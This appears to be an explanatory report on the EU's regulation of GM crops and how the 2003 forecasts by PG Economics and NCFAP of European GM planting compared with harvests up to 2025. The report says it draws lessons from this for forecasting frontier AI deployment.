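# How well experts forecast the spread of GM crops in Europe, and what that implies for forecasts of AI deployment

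## How GM crops were regulated in Europe and how much was planted

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants to which scientists have added new genes by genetic engineering. Farmers in North America and Argentina began planting them commercially in 1996. Around 2003, while the European Union was rewriting its rules for GM crops, consultants, government bodies, expert panels, banks and seed companies forecast how widely European farmers would grow them. Most expected large areas within ten years. These forecasts can now be checked against more than twenty harvests. Only one GM crop, a maize planted mainly in Spain, has lasted in Europe. Forecasters now face a similar question about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which the EU regulates under the AI Act of 2024.

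### The two traits

EU law defines a genetically modified organism as any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination, according to the legal digest EU Monitor. The property that the new genes give a plant is called a trait, and two traits account for nearly all the GM area in the world. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, that kills the plants around them, so the farmer can spray the growing field with one broad weedkiller instead of timing several selective ones. Insect-resistant crops make their own insecticide. Bt maize, the main example in Europe, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produces a protein that kills certain caterpillars, including two corn borers whose larvae tunnel into the stalk, where sprays hardly reach them.

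Farmers outside Europe took up both traits fast. In the United States, herbicide-tolerant soybeans covered 17% of the soybean area in 1997 and 68% in 2001, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers could plant the seed with their existing machinery, and they saved on labour and sprays in the first season. By industry counts, the world's GM area grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to nearly 68 million in 2003. It reached a record 216 million in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

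The gain from insect-resistant maize depends on how many corn borers there are, so a grower with few of them pays extra for the seed and gets little back. *Impact of Bt Maize Cultivation in Spain* (2008), a summary by the pro-GM organisation ISAAA, reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 402 maize farms in three Spanish provinces and found yield gains from zero to 12%.

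### How a crop wins approval

The EU authorises GM crops separately for import and for cultivation. An import authorisation lets a company sell or process a GM product in the EU, such as soybeans imported from Brazil and crushed for animal feed. A cultivation authorisation lets farmers plant the seed. A company can apply for import authorisation alone, and most do.

A company applies to a national authority, which passes the application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks. The company's dossier describes the inserted DNA, compares the plant with its conventional parent, reports tests for toxicity and allergy, and includes a method for detecting the product. A dossier for cultivation must also cover effects on insects that are not pests, the chance that the gene spreads to wild relatives, and the chance that the target pest becomes resistant.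 EFSA has six months to give its opinion, but time spent waiting for additional data it has requested doesn't count, and cultivation dossiers have taken years.

EFSA only advises. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it in a committee. A draft passes or fails by qualified majority, which today means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, the draft goes to an Appeal Committee (before 2011 it went to the Council of national ministers). If that body deadlocks too, the Commission has to take the final decision itself. It may adopt or reject its own proposal, as Inf'OGM, a French watchdog group critical of GM crops, explains.

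That fallback has become the normal route because governments have repeatedly deadlocked on GM products. The Commission has used it steadily for imports but hardly at all for planting. The European Parliament has protested, because it regards approval without a majority of states as a democratic deficit. For planting, the delay came after EFSA's opinion, in the votes and in the Commission's reluctance to overrule national governments. An expert who looked only at the written procedure would have expected EFSA's opinion to be the decisive step.

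After a GM crop is authorised for cultivation, breeders must still enter each variety in a national or EU seed catalogue, and governments may set rules to keep GM and conventional harvests apart. Portugal's rules are strict. Growers must take a course, notify the authorities and their neighbours, and either keep a distance from conventional maize or sow border rows, according to *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026), the yearly report of the Portuguese food and veterinary directorate (DGAV). Spain, which grows nearly all of Europe's GM maize, drafted a similar decree in 2004 but dropped it. It has no national law on the subject and relies on guidelines from the seed breeders' association.

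Governments could also ban an approved crop. Until 2015, they had to invoke a safeguard clause or an emergency measure, both of which required evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Austria did so in 1999 and Germany in 2009, according to Inf'OGM's list of national bans.

### From the first approvals to the 2026 regulation

The first European approvals came under a 1990 directive. The EU cleared a herbicide-tolerant soybean for import in 1996 and an insect-resistant maize, Bt176, for planting in 1997. On 22 April 1998 it authorised Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON810 for all uses, including import and cultivation, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from Anses, the French food safety agency.

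The EU stopped approving new GM products in about October 1998, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block further approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Consumers had turned against GM food, and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their shelves. No law established this moratorium, but the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a WTO panel found in 2006 that it had existed in practice.

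The EU meanwhile wrote the rules that the blocking governments had asked for. Directive 2001/18, which applied from October 2002, replaced the 1990 directive as the general law on releasing GM organisms into the environment. It made monitoring after approval compulsory and limited each consent to ten years. Two regulations followed in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 covers GM food and feed, and applications under it go through EFSA. Regulation 1830/2003 requires firms to keep records that trace GM products along the supply chain. Food and feed need a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM, or if any GM material was added deliberately. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed GM feed need no label, and this exemption has strongly influenced what Europe buys.

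The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission used its fallback power to approve a GM sweet maize for import. Import approvals have come regularly since, but the only new crop approved for planting was Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF had altered to yield purer starch for paper and other industrial uses. The Commission approved it in March 2010, more than thirteen years after the first application. According to Inf'OGM, Swedish farmers planted 103 hectares of it in 2010 and 25 in 2011, while German farmers planted 15 and then 2. BASF gave up on Amflora in Europe in 2012, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had skipped a step in consulting the member states. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety* lists MON810 and Amflora as the only two GM plants ever cleared for cultivation, but it omits Bt176, which was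 withdrawn in 2007.

The renewal of MON810's consent also stalled. Monsanto applied in 2007, and according to Inf'OGM, eight years passed between EFSA's opinion and the Commission's proposal to the member states. The states then reached no majority for or against the proposal. Under Regulation 1829/2003, an old authorisation continues until the Commission decides on its renewal, so farmers still plant MON810 under its 1998 consent.

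In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make governments agree on GM planting and gave them an opt-out. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* lets a member state ban the planting of an EU-approved GM crop on its territory. While an application is pending, a government can ask to have its territory left out of the authorisation, and the applicant has 30 days to respond. The government need not give reasons, according to Commission slides on a Hungarian government site. After approval, it can pass its own ban on grounds other than risk to health and the environment, such as land use or farm policy.

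Between 2 April and 3 October 2015, EU member states could ask to exclude GM crops that were already approved or awaiting approval. Nineteen of the then 28 members used this option to exclude MON810 from all or part of their territory, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Belgium and the United Kingdom asked to exclude it only from some regions. Seven other GM maize applications were pending, and many governments opted out of those too. The opt-outs did not affect planting that year because none of the five countries then growing GM maize had opted out, World Grain reported. But a company with a new GM crop could now expect a much smaller European market, even if the crop was approved.

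In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with recent gene-editing techniques fall under the GMO laws, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed separate rules for them. According to the Commission, these became Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, which has been in force since 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. The regulation covers plants whose developers changed the plant's own DNA at chosen points, or inserted genes only from species that breeders could already cross with it.

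The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that could have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes, and they are exempt from the GMO laws. All the others are in category 2 and still need authorisation. Governments may still ban the planting of category 2 crops, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026).

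The new law changes almost nothing for the crops that people were forecasting in 2003. Plants with genes from unrelated species, including MON810, stay under the old rules. Legislators also excluded from category 1 any plant with intended herbicide tolerance or a known insecticidal substance, whatever technique produced it. Nearly every forecast was based on those two traits.

### What farmers planted

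The longest record is the Spanish Ministry of Agriculture's *Superficie de maíz genéticamente modificado*, a series starting in 1998 that the ministry calculated from the seed sales companies declare to it. The early figures cover Bt176, which Spanish farmers grew first. They took up MON810 only in 2003, when breeders registered the first Spanish varieties, and since 2005 it has been the only insect-resistant maize approved for planting, according to the trade magazine Seed World. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, dates MON810 in Spain from 1998, which seems to conflate it with Bt176.

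Several other counts extend the series. AgroPages and Farmers Weekly's *Spanish GM maize area increases by 20%* reported the ministry's announcements for 2012 and 2013. EU totals for some years come from critics of GM crops, including GMWatch's *GM corn crops declining in Europe* (2010) and Noisette's *Europe* (2022), an Inf'OGM article that uses official data. The total for 2020 comes from a US Department of Agriculture report that the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that advocates for GM crops, reposted as *USDA* (2021). Critics and supporters hardly disagree about the area planted.

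The last column of the table is MON810's share of Spanish grain maize. The shares for 2005 and 2006 come from SeedQuest. The shares from 2021 on are the planted area divided by the grain maize area reported by the Spanish Ministry of Agriculture (2026).

| Year | Spain (ha) | EU (ha) | Share of Spanish grain maize | Source of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 22,317 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
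| 1999 | 24,952 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2000 | 25,816 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2001 | 11,540 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2002 | 23,280 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2003 | 32,249 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2004 | 58,219 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2005 | 53,226 | – | 12.8% | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
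| 2006 | 53,667 | – | 14.8% | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2007 | 75,148 | – | over 20% | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2008 | 79,269 | – | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2009 | 76,057 | 94,700 | – | Spanish Ministry of Agriculture; GMWatch |
| 2010 | – | 82,250 or 91,099 | – | Inf'OGM |
| 2011 | – | 114,229 | – | Inf'OGM |
| 2012 | 116,307 | – | 29.9% | AgroPages |
| 2013 | 138,543 | – | 32.6% | Farmers Weekly |
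| 2016 | – | 136,338 | – | Noisette |
| 2020 | – | about 102,000 | – | Genetic Literacy Project |
| 2021 | 96,606 | 100,927 | 27.0% | Noisette |
| 2022 | 67,620 | 69,910 | 21.5% | Noisette |
| 2023 | – | 48,225 | 20% at most | Anses |
| 2024 | 69,411 | 70,317 | 24.0% | Anses |
| 2025 | almost 70,000 (estimate) | – | about 22% | Guerrero |

Two EU totals exist for 2010 because sources differ on the Spanish figure.

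A forecaster in 2003 would have seen that Spain's GM crop area had stayed near 25,000 hectares for five years, apart from one sharp drop, and that the rest of the EU grew almost none. Spain's area nearly doubled in 2004, the year after MON810 varieties went on sale there, and by 2013 it was more than four times its 2003 level. A forecast of strong growth in Spain would therefore have been right. In some places the crop spread about as far as American experience would suggest. ISAAA's *Area under GM Maize in Spain Increased by 40 Percent in 2007* (2007) reports that over half the maize in Catalonia was GM in 2007.

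The area planted with MON810 has roughly halved since 2013, partly because low reservoirs led farmers to plant less maize. Spain's total maize crop and the MON810 area were both at their smallest in 2023. But between 2021 and 2022 the grain maize area fell by about 12% and the MON810 area by 30%, so farmers were also moving away from the GM seed itself.

Guerrero gives several reasons. About three quarters of the area lies in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is endemic, and growers elsewhere have little use for the trait. Only feed makers buy the grain, because most food manufacturers avoid GM ingredients so they don't have to label them, and maize for food sells for more. The event is also old, and seed companies have less and less reason to keep supplying such a small market.

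Published shares of GM maize are not always comparable. Noisette reports that the GM share of Spanish maize fell by half, from 32% in 2014 to 16% in 2022. But the 2022 figure is a share of grain and silage maize together (422,870 hectares, according to Eurostat), while the 2014 figure appears to be a share of grain maize alone. Measured against grain maize in both years, the share fell from about a third to about a fifth.

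MON810 makes up a very small share of the EU's maize area on any basis. Inf'OGM gives its share as 0.9% in 2016 and 0.7% in 2021, which implies a total maize area of 14 to 15 million hectares. If that total has held, the 70,317 hectares planted in 2024 were about 0.5%. The US Department of Agriculture's figure of 1% for 2020 implies a smaller total, presumably because it counts only grain maize.

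Other countries planted the crop and then stopped. According to Inf'OGM, French farmers sowed 2,000 hectares in 1998, though companies had enough seed for 20,000, and only 10 hectares in 2003. Planting then rose to 5,500 hectares in 2006 and about four times that in 2007, before the government banned MON810 in 2008. Germany banned it in 2009 and Poland in 2013.

Romania stopped growing GM crops without banning them. Its farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans on a large scale until the country joined the EU in 2007, where that soybean was authorised only for import. They then planted over 6,000 hectares of Bt maize in 2008 and 588 in 2011, with the government in favour throughout, according to Inf'OGM. By 2016 they had stopped altogether (Noisette, 2016, *UE : seule la péninsule ibérique cultive des OGM transgéniques*). The Czech Republic and Slovakia planted their last Bt maize that year.

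Portugal began growing MON810 in 2005, according to Ramos (2005) in *Biotechnology Annual*, and is the only other country that still grows it. Its area fell from 9,278 hectares in 2012 to 906 in 2024 and 575 in 2025, under 1% of the country's maize. DGAV's inspectors questioned eight of the remaining growers in 2025. All eight reported an economic gain, and seven meant to plant it again. The survey was small and included only farmers who still grew MON810, so it cannot explain why others stopped growing it.

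Bans therefore explain the limited planting of GM crops in France and Germany, and farmers' own choices explain much of it elsewhere. Many forecasts focused on herbicide-tolerant crops, but those forecasts cannot be checked against actual planting because the EU never approved a herbicide-tolerant crop that farmers went on to plant commercially. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would stop seeking approval to grow GM crops in the EU.

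### GM feed from abroad

European livestock eat far more GM crops than European farmers grow. Spain alone imports nearly 6 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it GM, according to Guerrero, and non-GM soybean meal makes up barely 2% of sales. Practically all compound feed sold in Spain is labelled as GM. Meat from animals raised on that feed carries no such label, so shoppers who would refuse tinned GM maize buy the pork without knowing from the packaging how the pigs were fed.

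Import rules have still disrupted trade. Spain's purchases of American maize collapsed from 1998 because cargoes could contain traces of GM types that US farmers were planting but the EU had not yet approved. Traders turned to Brazil, Ukraine and other EU countries. American maize returned as EU approvals caught up, and Guerrero expected shipments of more than 2 million tonnes for 2024/25. A forecast that GM products would spread on European farms would have done well for animal feed but badly for crops grown there.

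### Terms for judging forecasts

A forecast can be checked if it gives a quantity and a date, such as the hectares of GM maize in Spain in 2010. A conditional forecast describes what will happen if something else happens first, usually approval, so it can be checked only where that condition was met. Where the EU never approved a crop, the forecast may have been sound about how farmers would respond to approval and still have misled readers who assumed approval would come.

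A scenario describes a possible future, usually without a probability, so the outcome can't prove it wrong. We can only check whether the set of scenarios included something like what happened. The adoption share is the percentage of a crop's total area planted with the GM version, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which total was used. In 2024, MON810 covered 24% of Spain's grain maize area but only about 0.5% of the EU's maize area.

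## The consultants' forecasts of 2003: PG Economics and NCFAP

In February 2003 the British consultancy PG Economics announced *GM Crops in Europe – Planning for the End of the Moratorium*, which forecast adoption shares for eleven combinations of crop and trait in 2008 and 2013. In December the National Center for Food and Agricultural Policy (NCFAP), a research centre in Washington, published an estimate of how much nine GM crops could earn European farmers if governments let them plant the crops. The PG Economics forecast can be checked against actual harvests because it gives dates, which the NCFAP estimate does not.

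### The PG Economics forecast

The two directors of the British firm wrote most of its report. Graham Brookes, an economist, had already studied Bt maize on Spanish farms. Peter Barfoot, an agricultural economist, had spent twelve years at the Agricultural Genetics Company, a British biotechnology business. They had founded the consultancy in 1999. PG Economics' *Who We Are* lists seed companies, agrochemical makers, food processors, farmers' organisations, the British government and the European Commission among the firm's clients. The report cost £795, or £2,400 for an electronic copy that a company could share among its staff.

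Brookes and Barfoot expected the moratorium to end around the close of 2003. They thought GM maize seed would need another two or three years to become widely available, and GM rape and sugar beet seed three or four. For 2008 they forecast a GM share of no more than 10% in crops such as maize, because approvals took time, breeders had to move the new traits into leading varieties, and some consumers would still object. They expected these obstacles to matter much less by 2013, when farmers would buy GM seed wherever a pest or weed was bad enough, or the usual controls expensive enough, to make it worthwhile.

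The table compares their forecasts with the outcome. Shares are percentages of each crop's EU area. The actual maize shares are for grain maize in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU in 2003.

| Crop and trait | Expected on sale | Forecast for 2008 | Forecast for 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant maize | 2005–2007 | 10% | 25–30% | about 2% in 2008, 3.4% in 2013 |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize | 2005–2007 | 10% | 35–45% | none |
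| Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape | 2006–2008 | 0–5% | 20–30% | none |
| Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet | 2006–2008 | 5–10% | 40–50% | none |
| Insect-resistant cotton | 2006–2008 | 5–10% | 40–50% | none |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | 2006–2008 | 5–10% | 40–50% | none |
| Herbicide-tolerant wheat | 2008–2011 | 0% | 15–25% | none |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | 2007–2009 | 0–10% | 30–40% | none |
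| Herbicide-tolerant rice | 2007–2009 | 0–5% | 30–40% | none |
| Nematode- and fungus-resistant potatoes | 2010–2012 | 0% | 5–10% | none |
| Fungus-resistant oilseed rape | 2010–2012 | 0% | 5–10% | none |

Ten of the eleven crops were never grown commercially in the EU. EU membership reduced the planting of GM soybeans, because Romania gave them up when it joined. In 2006, Romania grew 137,300 hectares of GM crops, nearly all of them soybeans, according to *EU-27 Biotechnology Annual 2008*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Henard, Achilles and Williams, 2008).

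Lack of approval explains most of the zeros, but perhaps not the one for herbicide-tolerant maize. SeedQuest lists T25, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate, among three GM maize lines the EU authorised in 1997 and 1998. Ten years later, Henard and colleagues found European farmers growing only one GM maize, the insect-resistant MON810. Brookes and Barfoot had forecast a larger share for herbicide-tolerant maize than for insect-resistant maize.

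### The size of the maize error

Insect-resistant maize gives the best test of the forecast because it is the only crop on the list that farmers could buy throughout the ten years. The size of the error depends on which maize area is used as the denominator. Spanish farmers planted 138,543 hectares of MON810 in 2013, by their ministry's count, and Portuguese farmers planted 8,171, according to Inf'OGM. None of the other 13 countries that were EU members in 2003 grew any, so the total was 146,714 hectares. *EU-28 Cereals' Area and Production Estimates for Harvest 2013* (2014) puts the grain maize area of all 15 countries at 4,369,400 hectares, so MON810 was planted on 3.4% of that area.

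By 2013 the EU had 28 members and 9,827,600 hectares of grain maize. The newer members had added a lot of maize but hardly any GM maize. ITIF's *Alleged Decline in GM Crop Plantings Misses Forest for Trees* (2014), from a Washington think tank that favours the technology, quotes an industry count of 148,013 hectares of GM maize for the whole EU, or 1.5% of the grain maize area. The industry figure for Spain is slightly lower than the ministry's. Inf'OGM cites a total of about 15.1 million hectares for 2015 that includes maize cut green for fodder, which lowers the GM share to about 1%.

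| Maize area used | Hectares | Area implied by a 25–30% share | GM maize planted in 2013 | Actual share | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain maize, 15 members of 2003 | 4.37 million | 1.09–1.31 million ha | 146,714 ha | 3.4% | 7 to 9 times |
| Grain maize, 28 members | 9.83 million | 2.46–2.95 million ha | 148,013 ha | 1.5% | 17 to 20 times |
| Grain and fodder maize, 28 members (2015 area) | 15.1 million | 3.8–4.5 million ha | 148,013 ha | 1.0% | 26 to 31 times |

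The 15-member figure is the fairest, because Brookes and Barfoot were writing about the EU of early 2003. It is also the most favorable to their forecast, which was still at least seven times too high. Spain alone reached the forecast range.

The forecast for 2008 missed by less. Spain, Portugal and Germany together planted about 87,000 hectares that year, roughly 2% of the grain maize area of the 15 older members, against a forecast of 10%. For the whole EU, ISAAA's *New Figures Show Increase in European GM Crop Cultivation* (2008) reports an industry count of 107,719 hectares. Henard and colleagues give a lower total of 94,582 hectares because they use an early estimate for Spain and leave out Slovakia's 1,930 hectares. In 2008 a client could have seen that the forecast was about five times too high and that France had just banned the crop. The forecasters had expected the share to triple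 over the next five years.

### The three scenarios against events

Brookes and Barfoot described three scenarios, which they called optimistic, more likely and pessimistic for GM uptake. They gave no probabilities, and they announced a single set of percentages without tying it to any one scenario. The table lists the main assumptions and what happened.

| Assumption | Optimistic | More likely | Pessimistic | What happened |
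|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU lifts the moratorium on imports | autumn 2003 | end of 2003 | mid-2004 | May 2004 |
| EU lifts the moratorium on planting | autumn 2003 | mid-2004 | mid-2005 | one starch potato in 2010, no new maize |
| Time to process an application | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | over 13 years for the potato |
| GM traces tolerated in conventional seed | 2% | 1% | 0.3–0.5% | no tolerance agreed |
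| Brazil legalises GM planting | 2004 harvest | 2005 harvest | 2006 harvest | temporary permits for the 2004 harvest, permanent law in 2005 |
| Retailers rethink their non-GM policies as non-GM soy becomes dearer | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | most food makers still avoid GM ingredients |
| Hostility to GM food | falls as labels become familiar | declines slowly | stays high, and food firms avoid the label | food firms avoid the label |

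The pessimistic scenario was close on the import date and on the behaviour of food companies, but far too optimistic about planting. Under that scenario, approvals for planting would begin in mid-2005 and decisions would come within two years of an application. By June 2007 the EU had approved nine GM products since 1998, more than 35 were waiting, and the pace was slowing, according to the *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* (Cohen 2007), written at the US mission to the EU. In October 2012 the Commission still had 19 herbicide-tolerant crops awaiting a decision on planting, according to a Greenpeace press release reprinted in GMWatch's *US farmers warn EU* (2012).

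The pessimistic scenario was too gloomy in describing companies as having little interest in seeking approval to plant in the EU. They filed many applications and waited years for answers. Oilseed rape was an exception. Greenpeace (2012) noted that no company was then applying to grow herbicide-tolerant rape in the EU, though the forecast share for that crop in 2013 was 20–30%. The companies gave up soon afterwards. Inf'OGM reports that BASF withdrew three applications for GM potatoes in January 2013 and Monsanto withdrew its pending files in July.

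The three scenarios are also very similar, differing mainly in how long each step takes. The optimistic and pessimistic ones differ by less than two years on when the planting moratorium ends, by one year on how long an application takes to process, and by two years on when retailers change their minds. In all three, the EU goes on to approve crops for planting. Brookes and Barfoot offered no scenario in which governments deadlocked for a decade or banned crops that the EU had approved. Austria had already imposed such a ban in 1999, so national bans were a known possibility.

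The EU never agreed on a seed tolerance, so conventional seed with a detectable trace of an approved GM crop has to carry a GM label. That rule is stricter than any of the three scenarios.

The rules for keeping GM and conventional harvests apart also came closest to the pessimistic scenario. The USDA Foreign Agricultural Service reported that by 2006 seven governments had sent the Commission 20 draft laws, and that the Commission found ten of them would obstruct the free movement of goods. Portugal required GM maize to be grown 200 metres from conventional maize and 300 metres from organic maize. Henard and colleagues judged that this excluded GM maize from most Portuguese maize districts, where farms are too small to leave such gaps. They also described landowners writing restrictions into rental contracts, neighbours making threats and activists intimidating growers, none of which appears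 in the scenarios.

Brookes and Barfoot expected less trouble. In PG Economics' *Co-existence of GM and non GM crops in the UK* (2003), published that November, they argued that few buyers demanded non-GM versions of the crops due to be introduced in the next few years, with the possible exception of sugar beet. They pointed out that organic farmers had only 1,650 hectares of rape, sugar beet and fodder maize in Britain, 0.24% of the area of those crops. The following May they told the trade press that campaigners' claims about lack of demand and unavoidable contamination were exaggerated, according to FoodNavigator's *GM contamination claims 'exaggerated', claims study* (2004). But the area of organic land was a poor guide to demand for non-GM produce, because the supermarkets that refused GM ingredients applied that rule to ordinary food.

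The consultants expected retailers to decide that avoiding GM was too expensive. They reasoned that Brazil, then the main source of non-GM soybeans, would legalise GM planting, making non-GM soybeans scarce and at least 10% more expensive than GM ones. Brazil legalised GM planting early, and by 2008 non-GM soy was a niche product, while GM soy made up 80–95% of the soybean meal that European livestock ate. Yet retailers could keep GM ingredients out of labelled food at little cost, probably because the labelling rules exempt meat, milk and eggs. In September 2005 the consultants published a report that still argued GM avoidance would become more expensive, according to the list of releases in SeedQuest's *PG Economics Limited / GBC Ltd*.

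### NCFAP's estimate of what farmers could gain

Gianessi, Sankula and Reigner (2003), in *Plant Biotechnology*, asked how much farmers would gain if they could plant GM crops, but not when that might happen. They used a method that NCFAP had applied to the United States a year earlier. They chose crops that scientists had already modified successfully, with at least early results available on pest control in European conditions. They used published research and interviews with European scientists to work out what farmers in each country spent on controlling each pest, how much pesticide they used and how much of the harvest they still lost.

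Next they compared those costs with the costs of growing the GM crop, and counted the hectares on which the GM crop would leave the farmer better off. For those hectares they calculated the changes in yield, harvest value and production costs, and added these up to get the change in farm income. A Dutch consultant, Piet Schenkelaars, reviewed the case studies.

Sugar beet shows how the method works. European growers sprayed weedkillers four or five times a season at a cost of €197 per hectare, and the sprays cut the harvest by about 5%. Two sprays of glyphosate on a tolerant beet would cost €86 per hectare, saving €111 per hectare, or about €187 million a year over 1.69 million hectares. Avoiding the harvest loss would add 5 billion kilograms of beet, worth another €206 million at the average price implied by the study's figures. The total is close to the €390 million reported in the study.

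For all nine crops together, they estimated a GM area of 9.7 million hectares, about a seventh of the world total that year, and €1.6 billion a year in extra farm income. France had the largest share, with nearly 3.4 million hectares. The next table gives these figures by crop and the income per hectare calculated from them. It also compares the assumed share of the EU area with the share that PG Economics forecast for 2013.

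| Crop and trait | Hectares | Farm income a year | Income per hectare | Assumed share of EU area | PG Economics' range for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant wheat | 2,759,000 | €90 million | €33 | 20% | 15–25% |
| Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet | 1,688,000 | €390 million | €231 | 100% | 40–50% |
| Insect-resistant maize | 1,599,000 | €249 million | €156 | 41% | 25–30% |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize | 1,571,000 | €24 million | €15 | 40% | 35–45% |
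| Fungus-resistant potato | 1,164,000 | €417 million | €358 | 100% | 5–10% |
| Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape | 668,000 | €43 million | €64 | 25% | 20–30% |
| Herbicide-tolerant rice | 132,000 | €14 million | about €100 | 35% | 30–40% |
| Virus-resistant tomato | 125,000 | €305 million | about €2,400 | 53% in four countries | – |
| Virus-resistant stone fruit | 22,000 | €78 million | about €3,500 | – | – |

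The total area probably counts some maize fields twice, since one plant can carry both maize traits. Potatoes and sugar beet supply half of the income, and the authors assumed that every EU grower of either crop would switch. Tomatoes supply another fifth from just over 1% of the area. Nearly all of the tomato income comes from Italy, apparently because the authors credited a virus-resistant tomato with saving the whole San Marzano crop around Naples.

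Gianessi and colleagues stated their rule of grower behaviour in their conclusion: "Growers adopt new technology when it improves their financial conditions." The same conclusion included a counterexample, herbicide-tolerant sugar beet, which American regulators had approved but growers were not planting because they were unsure that anyone would buy the harvest. They began planting it commercially in 2007, and after two years it made up 95% of the US crop. It was therefore reasonable to assume full adoption where regulators had approved the crop and sugar companies would accept it, but Europe in 2003 met neither condition.

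For other crops the gain was small. Herbicide-tolerant maize would have earned a farmer an extra €15 per hectare. The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping GM and non-GM harvests apart and any discount for buyers who prefer non-GM grain, either of which could easily have wiped out the gain.

Some of the crops were also a long way from the market. The study noted that nobody had tested herbicide-tolerant rice in European fields, although early European results were one of its conditions for choosing a crop. Nobody was running field trials of herbicide-tolerant wheat in the EU either, and wheat accounts for more than a quarter of the 9.7 million hectares.

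### How a potential became a prediction

NCFAP's forecast is conditional on the EU approving the crops, companies selling them in suitable varieties, and buyers paying the usual price for the harvest. It has no target date, so the near-absence of GM crops in Europe today does not refute it.

Readers could still easily take the estimates for a prediction, partly because of the study's wording. The title uses the phrase "potential impact", but the country tables have a column headed "Projected Adoption", and the text says farmers "would likely" plant several of the crops on a given share of the land. The shorter versions left out more of the conditions. When the first three case studies came out in June 2003, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that farmers could earn an extra $1 billion a year if their governments allowed planting. The campaign group GMWatch reposted the story as *New study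 says European farmers would earn 1 billion a year* (2003), keeping that condition in the text but dropping it from the headline. SeedQuest, a seed industry site, carried a version of NCFAP's announcement titled *Plant biotechnology has growth potential in Europe*, which a seed company could read as a statement about its future sales.

### Shared numbers

The two forecasts are not independent, though they seem to support each other, especially on herbicide tolerance. In four cases, the share that Gianessi and colleagues used is exactly the midpoint of the range that Brookes and Barfoot had published ten months earlier. NCFAP used 25% for oilseed rape (from a range of 20–30%), 40% for herbicide-tolerant maize (35–45%), 20% for wheat (15–25%) and 35% for rice (30–40%).

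The authors credited the shares for rape and wheat to "a recent study" without naming it. For maize they wrote only that someone had estimated the figure, and for rice they gave no source. But their reference list includes the February 2003 report. They also explained the maize share by saying that conventional weedkillers had "limited effectiveness" or cost more than the GM alternative, which closely follows the wording of the British announcement. The four matching midpoints are also unlikely to be a coincidence.

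The borrowed shares account for 5.1 million of NCFAP's 9.7 million hectares, but only about a tenth of the income. NCFAP used its own shares for insect-resistant maize, sugar beet and potatoes, which it had published in June. All three are well above the British figures. For potatoes, NCFAP's share is 100%, compared with 5–10% in the British forecast, mainly because Brookes and Barfoot were forecasting a particular year, when they expected the trait to be new on the market.

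The NCFAP study also changed what the numbers meant. Brookes and Barfoot had offered them as forecasts for 2013, with some allowance for slow approvals and reluctant buyers. The NCFAP study used them as the share of land on which the crop would be profitable, with no date attached. Because its numbers for herbicide-tolerant crops came from Brookes and Barfoot, the agreement between the two studies was not independent confirmation.

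PG Economics also wrote a paper for the British Cabinet Office's Strategy Unit, *Consultancy support for the impact of GM crops on UK farm profitability* (2003), which appears in NCFAP's reference list. Powerbase's *PG Economics*, a profile on a campaigners' website, quotes the American agricultural economist Charles Benbrook, who found in 2009 that the British firm had in turn used NCFAP estimates of weedkiller use on American soybeans.

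### Who paid

Gianessi and colleagues say in their introduction that the NCFAP study was funded by Monsanto, the Swiss seed and pesticide company Syngenta, and two trade associations, EuropaBio in Europe and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) in the United States. NCFAP's project page leaves out EuropaBio, perhaps because it joined after the others. Leonard Gianessi, who directed the programme, told BioWorld (2003) that "our sponsors have no say in the methodology or results". He hoped people would not dismiss the work as industry-funded, but the reporter thought anti-GM protesters in Europe probably would.

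It is less clear whether the British firm's February report had a sponsor. The firm announced it as a product for sale and named none, but several of its later reports had industry sponsors that its press releases did not mention. According to Powerbase, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, whose members included Monsanto, Syngenta and Bayer, commissioned one of these, the November 2003 paper on keeping GM and non-GM crops apart in Britain. When the Strategy Unit published its study of GM crops in July 2003, GMWatch's *Blair's Strategy Unit Report on GM crops and responses* (2003) carried a complaint that a firm with such interests in biotechnology had written one of the background papers.

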